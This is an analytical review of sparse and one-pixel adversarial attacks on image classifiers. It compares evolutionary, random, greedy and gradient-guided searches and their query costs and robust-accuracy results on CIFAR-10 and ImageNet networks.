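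Lin and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on networks trained in six ways, including standard training, adversarial training and DeepDefense, and reported that all six were similarly vulnerable. They suggest that networks of similar design share sensitivities at individual pixels, and that gradient-based training methods probably give little protection against attacks that don't use gradients. The worked example supports the second point. A penalty on the gradient at v = 0.3 could reduce the slope there from 0.2 to 0 without changing the steep drop above 0.6. This would lower the margin at v = 1 to −0.7.

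The evidence for this observation is thin, because Lin and colleagues illustrate it with one image and give no success rates. Zhao and colleagues measured rates and found that adversarial training at least halved the share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to a single-pixel change. Such training therefore seems to protect against some of these changes, but a good score against gradient attacks doesn't measure how many still fool the network.

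## How do methods without gradients avoid trying every pixel?

Black-box methods use only the network's outputs, either because its gradients are unavailable or because they may be unreliable. These methods save queries by testing candidates at random, which works when many of them succeed, or by using the outputs of earlier trials to choose later ones. Unlike a complete search, most of them can't prove that no candidate succeeds.

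### Random pixels, then their neighbours

The random search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan needs only the predicted label. It picks a location, pushes each of its colour channels to a strong value, and checks whether the label changes. Each channel keeps its sign on the network's rescaled input, where dark values are negative and bright ones positive, so a dark channel stays dark and a bright one stays bright. The search therefore tries one colour per location, while a corner search tries eight.

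The program makes half as many trials as the image has pixels, and it may draw the same location twice. On a CIFAR-10 image, 512 draws reach about 403 different locations, or 39% of them. The share of draws that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the share of locations vulnerable to this particular change.

On CIFAR-10, the largest perturbation changed the label for nearly 80% of the pixels tried. That perturbation was 100 units on the rescaled input's scale, far outside the range of a real image, so the result is weak evidence about valid images. A perturbation of one unit sometimes changed the label from car to truck or from cat to dog. On ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan perturbed 50 random pixels at once and allowed 5,000 trials per image.

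Their local search keeps every value in range and uses the probability that the network gives the correct class:

1. Pick 10% of the locations at random.
2. Push each of these pixels separately, submit the copy, and note the probability of the correct class.
3. Take the five pixels whose push lowered it most, and change all five in the image.
4. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image.
5. Otherwise, test the pixels in a small square around each of the five, and return to step 3.

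After changing a pixel, the search can't change it again for the next 30 rounds. Each round after the first needs at most about 500 queries, and the search runs for up to 150 rounds, so the maximum is about 75,000 queries. Most successful searches on CIFAR-10 were probably much shorter. They changed 31 to 38 pixels on average, which would take six to eight rounds at five pixels per round, and fewer than 4,000 queries.

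Step 5 relies on vulnerable pixels having vulnerable neighbours, which Vargas and Su later confirmed for one-pixel changes. Step 3 is less sound because the program makes a different change from the one it tested. It multiplies each channel value by 1.5 and, if the result is out of range, wraps it round to the other end. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and then −0.8, so a channel that the test made brighter ends up darker. The test shows that the network is sensitive to the pixel, not that the change will help, and the program keeps all five changes even if they raise the probability of the correct class.

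The method still worked well on small images, raising the error rate of four CIFAR-10 networks to about 98%. It was less effective on larger images, although this is partly obscured in the error rates because they include the many mistakes the networks made before the attack. On the 96 × 96 photographs of the STL-10 collection, the search made the networks misclassify between 27% and 53% of the images they had classified correctly. On ImageNet, it did so for between 48% and 85%, changing about 200 to 280 pixels.

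Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe each round of their local search as an implicit estimate of the gradient. To check this on ImageNet, they ranked pixels by the size of their true gradient. The top 10% contained just over 23% of the pixels that the search had chosen, which is more than the 10% expected by chance but still a minority.

### Evolving a position and a colour

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses differential evolution, a general method for improving a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, namely the column and row of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The program starts with 400 candidates at random positions, with random colours centred on mid-grey. In each generation, it creates one new candidate, or child, for every existing one:

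child = x₁ + 0.5 × (x₂ − x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three different candidates chosen at random.

Suppose x₁ is (12, 20, 200, 40, 90), x₂ is (18, 16, 240, 100, 30) and x₃ is (10, 22, 180, 60, 110). Subtracting x₃ from x₂ gives (8, −6, 60, 40, −80), and half of that is (4, −3, 30, 20, −40). Adding this half to x₁ gives a child at column 16 and row 17, with the colour (230, 60, 50).

The program submits the child and compares it with the existing candidate that has the same number in the population. The program keeps whichever one gives the target class a higher probability in a targeted search, or the correct class a lower probability in the untargeted ImageNet search. It repeats this for up to 100 generations.

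The step size adjusts automatically. At first the candidates are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the children land all over the image. As the survivors gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes local. Each child competes with only one existing candidate, so a single good candidate can't take over the population immediately, and the search continues in several areas of the image.

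Evolutionary search can only help if a candidate's score helps predict the scores of nearby candidates. Su and colleagues plotted the best score over the generations for images they had successfully attacked. Sometimes the probability of the correct class fell smoothly, which suggests that the search was following a trend. At other times it dropped abruptly between two generations, as it would if a new candidate had landed on a vulnerable pixel by chance.

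### How often does one pixel work?

In October 2017, the first version of the paper by Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel was enough to make the network misclassify 73.8% of test images, with an average confidence of 98.7% in the wrong label. The final version gives success rates of 67.97% on CIFAR-10 and 16.04% on ImageNet, with average confidences of 74.03% and 22.91% respectively.

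The 67.97% is the average for three networks on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle. This version has 300,000 test images, including some that were rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. The next table compares this average with the results on the original test images.

| Network | Kaggle images, evolution | Kaggle images, random trials | Original images, evolution | Average evaluations per success (Kaggle) |
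|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 41.72% | 35.20% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% | 20,000 |

The rates on the original images average about 30%, less than half the headline figure. Su and colleagues say the rates are lower because the networks are more accurate and confident on clean images. The Kaggle test also included images that the networks already misclassified, which are not strictly adversarial inputs. The networks got 13% to 17% of images wrong, so these images can explain only part of the gap. The 30% figure is the better measure of how often one pixel can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

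The Kaggle rates also combine nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeded. This seems to matter little, since on the original images nine targeted searches together broke 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% of images on the three networks, about as many as a single untargeted search. The nine searches also showed that changing one pixel could move the average Kaggle image to about two other classes, and could move one picture of a dog to any of the other nine.

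The search succeeds more often when it can change more pixels. On the all convolutional network, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate from 68.71% to 86.53%.

It is hard to tell how much of the success is due to evolution. The random trials in the table, which chose both the pixel and its colour at random, still caused the networks to misclassify between 16% and 50% of the images. But the paper describes 100 random trials per image in one sentence and 80,000 evaluations in another. If the number was 100, evolution had hundreds of times more attempts. If it was 80,000, the random search tried an average of about 78 colours at each location, and its failure on most VGG16 images would be much stronger evidence that evolution helps.

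### Evolution compared with a full scan

With 400 children in each of 100 generations, one run of the attack takes up to 40,000 evaluations, nearly five times the 8,192 needed for a single-pixel corner search on the same image. Even successful runs averaged 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations, partly because the targeted Kaggle runs continued until the network was more than 90% confident in the target class, well past the first success.

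A corner search is also better for finding which wrong labels are possible. Every query returns the network's predicted class, so a single scan covers all nine wrong classes. Nine evolutionary runs, one for each wrong class, take up to 360,000 evaluations, enough for about 44 scans. However, evolution can pick any colour, and it may find an intermediate shade that works when all eight corners fail. On an image this small, someone who suspects that this is common could use the 40,000 queries of one run to try 39 colours at every location.

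Evolution makes more sense on larger images. Su and colleagues resized 105 ImageNet photographs to 227 × 227 pixels, for which a corner search would take 412,232 queries. They kept the limit of 40,000 queries, less than a tenth of that number, and changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of the images. A search that tries so few of the possible changes will miss some vulnerable images, so the true share could be higher.

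Evolutionary search can also be used for goals other than changing a single pixel. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) uses it to reduce both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. An attack that limits only the number of pixels tends to produce glaring dots that are easy to detect.

### Combining the best single changes

CornerSearch, the method of Croce and Hein, begins with the complete scan and then reuses the results:

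1. Try all eight corner values at every location, and stop if any trial succeeds.
2. For each wrong class, rank the locations by how far their best colour closed the gap between that class and the correct one.
3. Draw pairs of locations at random, favouring the top of each ranking, and give each location its best colour.
4. If no pair works, draw sets of three, and continue until a set works or the search reaches its pixel limit.

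The first step is an exhaustive search of single-pixel corner changes, but the later steps only sample the combinations.

The ranking is useful if the effects of changing separate pixels roughly add up. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and the three best single changes lower it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the effects add, the best pair leaves a margin of 0.1, and all three together bring it to −0.1. But the effects may overlap, particularly if two of the pixels are neighbours and feed the same units in the network. The best two changes might then lower the margin by only 0.6 together, instead of 0.8. Drawing many different sets helps because some of them leave out one of the overlapping pixels.

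CornerSearch tries small sets before larger ones, which helps explain why it needed so few pixels in Croce and Hein's comparison with gradient methods. But it can take many queries. At 10,000 combinations for each set size, if no tested change of up to ten pixels works, the search takes 8,192 + 9 × 10,000 = 98,192 queries.

### Swapping pixels at random

Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, uses random search instead of scanning every pixel. Given a pixel budget k, it starts by changing k random pixels to random corner values. At each step, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, changes the same number of new ones, and submits the result to the network. It keeps the new image only if its margin is lower than the previous image's, a rule called greedy acceptance. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on, so later steps make finer adjustments.

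Each step uses one query, whatever the size of the image. The search can therefore run under any query limit and still test complete sets of k pixels from the start. CornerSearch, by contrast, would use its first 401,408 queries on a 224 × 224 image to test changes to one pixel at a time.

The swaps work because a good set of pixels usually has better sets close to it. If the attack can change ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, each swap removes one of the ten, adds one of the other 1,014 and gives it one of eight colours, so there are 81,120 possible swaps. If 800 of them lower the margin, a random swap succeeds about once in 100 tries. When only eight are left, finding one takes about 10,000 tries. The search therefore progresses quickly at first and then slows down, and a long run of failed swaps could mean either that the margin is as low as possible or that the search has missed the remaining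 improvements by chance.

With a budget of one pixel, the method loses its advantage. Swapping the only changed pixel for another keeps nothing from the previous candidate, so the result of one trial doesn't influence the next, and the search becomes random guessing with possible repeats. If only one of the 8,192 corner candidates works, 8,192 random guesses miss it 37% of the time, while a scan of the same length always finds it. Keeping a list of tried candidates would prevent repeats and turn the search into a full scan in random order.

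### Learning what to try first

OPPSLA, the system in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023), learns from other images before attacking a new one, whereas many single-pixel methods start from scratch on every image. It starts with a sketch, a search program with some of its conditions left blank. The blanks are filled with conditions about the image's pixels and the network's output. To find conditions that reduce the number of queries, OPPSLA uses a random search, running versions of the program on a set of training images. It then uses the finished program to attack new images.

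According to *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, the learned programs match or exceed the success rates of existing one-pixel attacks, often with a tenth of the queries. The programs also work on networks other than the one they were learned on. This matters because learning a program takes queries too, so the method saves queries overall only if the program is used to attack enough images or networks.

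Trying candidates in a better order can greatly reduce the number of queries, but only on vulnerable images. If ten of the 8,192 corner candidates work on a CIFAR-10 image, a search in random order finds the first after 745 queries on average. Moving all ten into the first tenth of the list would reduce that average to about 75. When no candidate works, a search must try all 8,192 to prove it, whatever the order. If 30% of images are vulnerable, as in the tests on the original CIFAR-10 images, and each has ten working candidates, the average over all images is 5,958 queries in random order and 5,757 in the better order, a reduction of about 3%.

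The search order matters more if the searcher gives up on proof and stops after a fixed number of queries. With a limit of 1,000, a searcher would break about 73% of these vulnerable images using a random order and all of them using the better order. Learning what to try first is therefore most useful to an attacker who pays for each query and can move on to another image, and it does little for someone who wants to certify that an image is safe.

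### Every colour, one pixel at a time

GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, also depends on trying the right pixels first, but it uses gradients to order them. The searcher can't compute the gradients of the network under attack, so GreedyPixel uses a substitute network that the searcher has full access to. For each pixel, it sums the absolute values of the substitute's gradients across the pixel's channels, then sorts the pixels from the largest sum to the smallest. This requires no queries to the target network.

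The program then works through the list. In the version with a limit of ε on each value, it does the following at each pixel:

1. Try all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for red, green and blue, leaving the rest of the current image as it is.
2. Find the combination with the lowest margin on the target network.
3. Keep it if the margin is lower than before, and otherwise leave the pixel alone.
4. Stop if the network misclassifies the image, or else go to the next pixel.

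The fixed order keeps a full pass over a CIFAR-10 image to 8,192 queries. Drawing pixels at random would take many more, because the program would often draw pixels it had already visited. Wang and colleagues use a standard result from probability, which shows that reaching all 1,024 pixels takes about 7,700 random draws on average, compared with 1,024 in a fixed order.

The substitute only affects the order, so a bad one wastes queries but can't make the program accept a harmful change. This is a considerable advantage over attacks that rely entirely on a substitute, three of which fooled the target network on 8% to 12% of CIFAR-10 images with ε at 4/255. GreedyPixel fooled it on all of the images, using an average of 1,997 queries, enough to visit about 250 pixels. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained substitutes gave a better order than ordinary networks or random ordering.

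With no limit on the size of each change, GreedyPixel broke every CIFAR-10 image with an average of 318 queries, while BruSLe, a black-box sparse attack, broke 98.7% with 367. However, BruSLe could change only ten pixels, while GreedyPixel had no pixel budget and could change about 40 in 318 queries. The result doesn't show which would do better with the same pixel budget.

### Why the best steps can miss the best combination

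With greedy acceptance, the margin never rises, but the program may not reach the lowest margin that the limit allows, because the best change to one pixel can depend on the changes to the others. The table shows two made-up networks and an image with two grey pixels, a and b, whose values can each go up or down by ε.

| Pixel a | Pixel b | Margin, network 1 | Margin, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
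| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Up | Unchanged | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Down | Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Up | Up | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Up | Down | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Down | Up | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Down | Down | 0.6 | −0.2 |

On network 1, the program visits a first and moves it up, which lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.8. It then moves b up, and the pass ends with a margin of 0.5. Now that b has changed, moving a down instead of up would bring the margin to −0.1 and cause an error. The program finds this on a second pass, when it returns to a.

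Wang and colleagues state that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss. The example shows that this is not always true, because a pixel's best value may change after the program moves on to other pixels. The statement holds once the program completes a full pass without accepting any change.

Further passes don't help on network 2. The program again moves both pixels up and reaches a margin of 0.4. From there, moving either pixel down alone raises the margin to 0.6, so the program rejects both changes. Moving both down at once would bring the margin to −0.2, but the program never tries that. An exhaustive search would try all four combinations of up and down and find the error.

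CornerSearch can miss such pairs too, because two pixels that work only in combination rank low in the scan. Sparse-RS can find them because it can swap both pixels in a single step, but it has to pick the right pair and the right colours by chance. Starting GreedyPixel from a different image or visiting the pixels in another order may also give a better result.

Wang and colleagues argue that repeated passes usually end close to the best possible result, and on CIFAR-10 GreedyPixel typically succeeded long before the end of its first pass. On larger images, it runs out of queries before the choice of combination matters much. The limit of 20,000 queries in their ImageNet tests covered only 2,500 pixels, or about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Within that limit, and with ε at 4/255, GreedyPixel made ResNet-50 misclassify 60.0% of the images. It succeeded on all of them when it could order the pixels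 using the target network's gradient and make as many queries as it needed.

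## Which methods break the most inputs for the same computation?

Sparse-PGD uses gradients, unlike Sparse-RS, and each method breaks images that the other misses. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD did better on networks trained against changes of small overall size, while Sparse-RS did better on networks trained against small changes to every pixel or against sparse attacks. They therefore combined both in their ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack. They left out the original AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes and momentum because these didn't improve results when the number of changed pixels was limited.

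The ensemble can take 70,000 forward-pass units per image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, introduced a single search that takes up to 30,000. The search uses the gradient to suggest changes and the measured margin to decide which to keep.

### Proposing and accepting

The paper describes every sparse attack as a loop that proposes a changed image, then either accepts it as the starting point for the next proposal or rejects it. Sparse-PGD accepts every proposal, even when the margin rises, while Sparse-RS accepts one only if the loss improves. Exhaustive search also fits this description, since it proposes each candidate on its list and always returns to the original image.

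The acceptance rule matters most when the gradient gives no useful information. Suppose that an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and that the attack may change 20. The network makes an error once ten of the changed pixels are helpful ones. If the attack accepts everything and has no idea which pixels are helpful, every proposal is a fresh guess. The chance that a guess contains ten helpful pixels is at most

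C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

so the attack needs about 70 million steps. An attack that keeps only the swaps that lower the margin can collect helpful pixels one at a time. Swapping one random pixel per step, it finds the first after about 20 steps on average. The tenth takes about 45 steps, because fewer helpful pixels remain and some swaps would remove one it already has. The total is about 300 steps.

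This calculation assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up, which is realistic for a single swap. On all 17 networks measured in the paper, the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and dropping another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of doing both. The calculation also assumes that every guess is fresh, which is less realistic because Sparse-PGD keeps a running score for each location and so can build on earlier steps without rejecting any.

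### The error in a first-order prediction

The limit on the error of a first-order prediction, λc/2, follows from how far the slope can drift as a pixel moves to its new colour. The slope changes at a rate of at most λ, so after the pixel has moved a distance d, it is off by at most λd. The error in the slope starts at zero and grows along the way, so its average is at most λd/2. Multiplying by the distance gives

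error in the predicted margin change ≤ λd²/2 ≤ λc/2.

The last step holds because each of the pixel's c channels can move by at most 1, so d² is at most c.

The grey pixel from the discussion of corner values shows how quickly the error in a linear estimate grows. Its margin was 4(t − 0.5)² − 0.1, where t is the shade. At its original shade of 0.1, the slope is −3.2, and λ is 8. By the linear estimate, brightening the pixel by 8/255 should lower the margin by 0.100, and it lowers it by 0.096. Turning the pixel white should lower the margin by 2.88 but raises it by 0.36. The second change in shade is about 29 times as large as the first, and the error is more than 800 times as large.

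If the add score (the predicted drop from changing a pixel to its best colour) is greater than λc/2, the change is certain to lower the margin. Choosing between two pixels is harder, because both scores can be wrong. Their order is certain to be right only if the scores differ by more than the two error limits combined.

The colour pixel used earlier to explain the add score had gradients of 1, −2 and 0.4, and its best corner colour, green, had a score of 2.4. If λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so turning the pixel green lowers the margin by at least 2.1. Another pixel with a score of 2.0 could lower the margin by up to 2.3, so either pixel could be the better choice. The scores are still accurate enough to show that green is better than a random colour. A random corner should lower the margin by 0.7 on average, which is 1.7 less than green. Even with the largest possible errors in both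 figures, green lowers the margin by at least 1.1 more.

The bound can't show how often the gradient gives the right colour or pixel in practice. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* doesn't estimate λ for any network. Most networks also have units that switch on and off, which makes the slope jump, and no finite λ holds across such a jump.

### How often the gradient was right

The paper therefore compared predictions with results at images the search visited in its first 1,000 steps. The networks included nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection. Five of these were trained against small changes to every value, and four against changes of small overall size. Two more CIFAR-10 networks were trained against Sparse-PGD. The first three columns of figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative number means the gradient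 was misleading.

| Networks | Predicted and true effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to drop | Best corner colour chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| Two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
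| Five ImageNet | −0.21 to 0.04 | −0.17 to 0.12 | 0.43 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

The gradient predicted poorly which pixel to add, even on the robust models, where it did best. On those models, it picked the best of the eight corner colours two to three times as often as chance (12.5%), but was still wrong about two times in three.

The ranking of pixels to drop was more reliable than the ranking of pixels to add on all five ImageNet networks, the standard CIFAR-10 network and five of the nine robust ones. On the other four, the ranking of pixels to add was at least as reliable. Pixels to drop are probably easier to rank for two reasons. On ImageNet with a budget of 50, the search picks from 50 changed pixels when it drops one, but from 50,126 unchanged pixels when it adds one, and the top of such a long list tends to fill with pixels whose scores are badly overestimated. The changed pixels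 also belong to a set the search has accepted, so their effects are probably larger and easier to tell apart.

Results for the highest-scoring pixels support the first explanation. On one robust ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of unchanged pixels were predicted to lower the margin by an average of 0.074 each, but they raised it by 0.020. Pixels outside the top 10% raised it by only 0.003, so a search that always took the top-ranked pixel would have done worse than one that picked at random. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the top 0.1% lowered the margin by an average of 0.072, less than a sixth of the predicted 0.461, while the other pixels raised it slightly.

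The gradient was misleading on both networks trained against Sparse-PGD. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. They found that the loss is more "craggy" in training against sparse attacks than against other kinds of change. On such a surface, the slope at one image is a poor guide to the loss after a full pixel change. They also found that networks trained with a one-step sparse attack can learn to resist that attack without becoming robust, and traced this to the attack's poor choice of locations.

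### Gradient-guided random search

The search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* follows the gradient more closely where the measurements suggest that it is more reliable:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, run the network, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Give every unchanged pixel its add score, and estimate how much each changed pixel is contributing.
3. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, with a mild preference for high add scores.
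4. Draw the same number of changed pixels to drop, with a strong preference for low contributions.
5. Restore the dropped pixels to their original colours, and set each added pixel to the corner colour that the signs of its gradients indicate.
6. Run the network on the new image. Keep the image if its margin is lower, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
7. After a failure, put the pixels from step 3 and step 4 on a "tabu list", and don't draw them again until the search accepts a change or runs short of pixels.
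8. Repeat from step 2 until the network misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

As in Sparse-RS, the search swaps most of the k pixels at first and only one or two at a time near the end.

The temperature, T, controls how strong the preferences are. The program converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and makes the chance of drawing a pixel proportional to exp(z/T). For adding, T is 4, so a pixel three standard deviations above average is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one. For dropping, T is 1, so a pixel whose contribution is three standard deviations below average is 20 times as likely to be dropped as an average one.

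The mild setting keeps the search from proposing the same few pixels repeatedly. On three robust ImageNet networks, a temperature of 2 would have concentrated the additions on the equivalent of about two pixels out of 50,000. The tabu list also prevents repeats, which matters because the top-ranked pixels are often bad choices.

### Robust accuracy under each attack

The paper compared the attacks on 18 main settings: 13 combinations of network and pixel budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy on four of these settings, chosen because the attacks rank differently on them. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

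| Attack | Standard CIFAR-10 network, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of small overall size, 20 pixels | sTRADES, 20 pixels | XCiT, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, updating selected pixels | 8.7% | 6.3% | 84.0% | 30.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, updating all pixels | 18.6% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 33.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 10.9% | 61.4% | 40.3% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack (all three above) | 5.7% | 4.7% | 61.3% | 28.4% |
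| Gradient-guided random search | 6.0% | 6.4% | 58.0% | 26.4% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 26.9% | 85.8% | 37.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 15.1% | 85.1% | 55.1% |
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 58.4% | 83.3% | 58.6% |

sTRADES is one of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against Sparse-PGD. XCiT is a vision transformer for ImageNet, trained against small changes to every value. Random search is far ahead of Sparse-PGD on sTRADES, where the gradient is misleading, and about ten points behind it on XCiT. The new method is the strongest on both. Zhong and Liu had measured sTRADES on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found similar robust accuracies of 61.8% under Sparse-RS and 81.7% under the better Sparse-PGD run, so the figures for the older attacks look sound.

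The new method was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight of the 18 settings, about equal in nine and significantly weaker in one. It missed some images that the ensemble broke. On XCiT, combining the two left 23.4% of images unbroken, three percentage points fewer than the new method alone.

The ensemble beat the new method on the network in the table's second column of results, where it broke 50 images that the new method missed and missed 15 that the new method broke. One run of Sparse-PGD, using the same amount of computation as the new method, also did slightly better than the new method on that network. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 100 pixels, the ensemble and Sparse-PGD alone each left 0.3% of images unbroken, compared with 0.9% for the new method.

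Changing the pixel budget can reverse which of the older attacks does better on the same network. On the standard ResNet-50, Sparse-RS beat Sparse-PGD at 20 pixels, leaving 20.0% of images unbroken compared with 23.9%. At 100 pixels, it left 1.7%.

### Attacks with other goals

σ-zero and GreedyPixel were built for other purposes, so the table doesn't show how well they perform at their own tasks. σ-zero looks for the fewest changed channel values, while the comparison counts a success only if the changed pixels fit the budget.

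σ-zero did much better in its original tests, but those also measured computation differently. Cinà and colleagues counted a backward pass as one query, so they gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries for every 1,000 steps of σ-zero. If a backward pass counts as two, Sparse-RS should have had 3,000. They also cite *AttackBench* (2024), a separate benchmark of more than 100 attacks in which σ-zero came close to the best result from all the attacks combined. It allows each attack 2,000 queries. If an attack needs a fixed budget for the size of the change, the benchmark uses ten search steps to find the smallest budget that works, and these steps share the 2,000 queries. Sparse-PGD would get about 200 queries for each budget it tries, while σ-zero can use all 2,000 in a single run. This is fair if the goal is to find the smallest change, but it is weak evidence of which attack is best at a known budget.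 The benchmark also isn't an independent check on σ-zero, since the two papers have the same lead author.

GreedyPixel normally makes small changes, and it can make them at any pixel in the image. In this comparison, it could change only the k pixels with the largest gradients, which kept it within the budget. It could test different colours at those pixels, but it couldn't replace a badly chosen pixel with another. Wang and colleagues designed GreedyPixel so that it can recalculate the order of the pixels during the search, which isn't possible with a fixed list. Its poor results here therefore mainly reflect how badly the gradient ranks pixels to change.

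PGD₀ was designed for a fixed pixel budget, so a mismatch with that budget can't explain its poor results. These results fit the earlier evidence that its projection step often gets it stuck.

### Equal steps are not equal computation

The new method and a single run of Sparse-PGD had the same amount of computation. Sparse-RS, which computes no gradients, had a third as much, and the ensemble had up to 7/3 as much.

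The paper also tested an early version of the new method with more computation to match the ensemble. This version had no tabu list and a weaker preference for which pixels to drop, but it did about as well as the final version on CIFAR-10.

| Search | Units per image, at most | Standard CIFAR-10 network, 5 pixels | Network trained against changes of small overall size, 20 pixels | sTRADES, 20 pixels |
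|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version, one run | 30,000 | 6.0% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Both Sparse-PGD runs | 60,000 | 8.6% | 4.9% | 80.3% |
| Early version, two runs | 60,000 | 4.6% | 5.1% | 55.8% |
| Early version, one longer run | 69,000 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 55.3% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 70,000 | 5.7% | 4.7% | 61.3% |

With about the same computation as the ensemble, the longer run was significantly stronger on eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, level on four, and weaker on one, a network where the ensemble had also won before. Two separate runs used less computation than the longer run but beat it on nine of the 13 settings. Restarting the search can evidently help more than taking extra steps from an image where it has stalled.

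The comparison does not include Sparse-RS with 30,000 queries, which would match the new method's computation. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, so part of its 3.4-point deficit on sTRADES may come from using less computation. The results show that the new method does better per step, but they don't establish that it does better for the same amount of computation.

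A step with a gradient takes three times as much computation as a random swap, so the search has to accept gradient-guided proposals about three times as often for the gradient to be worthwhile, assuming that accepted changes help equally. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, it accepted them 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps in the first 100 steps, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often over the first 1,000. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, it accepted them less often than random swaps from the start. These rates suggest that the gradient is worth the extra computation early in the search on most of these models, and less reliably later. Similarly, Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD was well ahead of Sparse-RS when both had fewer than 1,000 steps.

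The new method could probably use less computation. It computes a gradient for every proposed image but uses the gradient only if it accepts the image. If it ran the backward pass only after accepting, a rejected step would take one unit instead of three. With 5% of proposals accepted, 10,000 steps would take 11,000 units, not much more than Sparse-RS takes.

The new method compares better on running time than on unit counts. On one GPU, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the official Sparse-RS program took 277 to 423 seconds despite needing a third as much computation. The three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds in total, or 3.7 to 5.0 times as long as the new method.

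These totals include running every member on every image, but Sparse-AutoAttack skips images it has already broken. On the network trained against changes of small overall size, its first run leaves only about 58 of every 1,000 images for the other two, so the real difference is probably much smaller. On sTRADES, skipping saves little time because most images survive both Sparse-PGD runs. Zhong and Liu timed Sparse-AutoAttack at 148 minutes there, about the same as the combined time of its three members run separately.

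### Acceptance matters more than the gradient

The method was also tested with parts removed one at a time. When the search accepted every proposal, it left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken on five CIFAR-10 settings, and 9.1 to 24.0 points more on the five ImageNet networks. Removing every use of the gradient from the early version left only 1.3 to 5.9 points more images unbroken on the same CIFAR-10 settings.

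An attack can work without rejecting bad steps. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, yet in all ten cases it broke more images than the version of the new method that also does so. On the network trained against changes of small overall size, Sparse-PGD left 5.8% of images unbroken, while that version left 24.4%. The new method keeps no running scores for its locations, so it loses its progress if it doesn't test steps before accepting them.

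The gradient helped most in choosing colours. Giving added pixels a random corner colour lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 2.5 points, while drawing pixels without regard to their scores lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3.

The tabu list made little difference in most CIFAR-10 settings but improved results by 4.0 points on sTRADES, where the search closely follows a misleading ranking of which pixels to drop. In a calculation based on the measured effects, strongly preferring pixels with low contributions cut the chance of a successful single swap on sTRADES from 2.6% to 1.3%. The tabu list limits this harm by forcing the search to try other pixels.

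On sTRADES, removing the gradient made the attack 3.8 points weaker, even though the gradient ranked pixels worse than chance and chose colours no better than chance. The paper does not explain why. The measurements cover only the first 1,000 steps, so the gradient may become more useful later.

Nobody had published an independent test of the method by early December 2026, less than three weeks after the paper appeared. The authors chose three of the final settings by comparing nine variants on two of the ImageNet networks later used in the evaluation, although with different images. The gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two networks and 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three ImageNet networks.

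### No complete search in the comparison

None of the attacks tried every combination of pixels. At the paper's smallest budget of three pixels, a complete search of corner values would take 9.1 × 10¹⁰ queries per CIFAR-10 image. Sparse-AutoAttack failed to break 20.6% of images at that budget on the standard network, and some of them may have three-pixel adversarial inputs that every attack missed.

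Of the methods in earlier comparisons, CornerSearch comes closest to a complete search, but it did badly at larger pixel budgets. On sTRADES with 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu found that CornerSearch failed to break 69.9% of a sample of 1,000 images, while Sparse-RS failed to break 61.8% of the full test set. CornerSearch also took about ten times as long per image.

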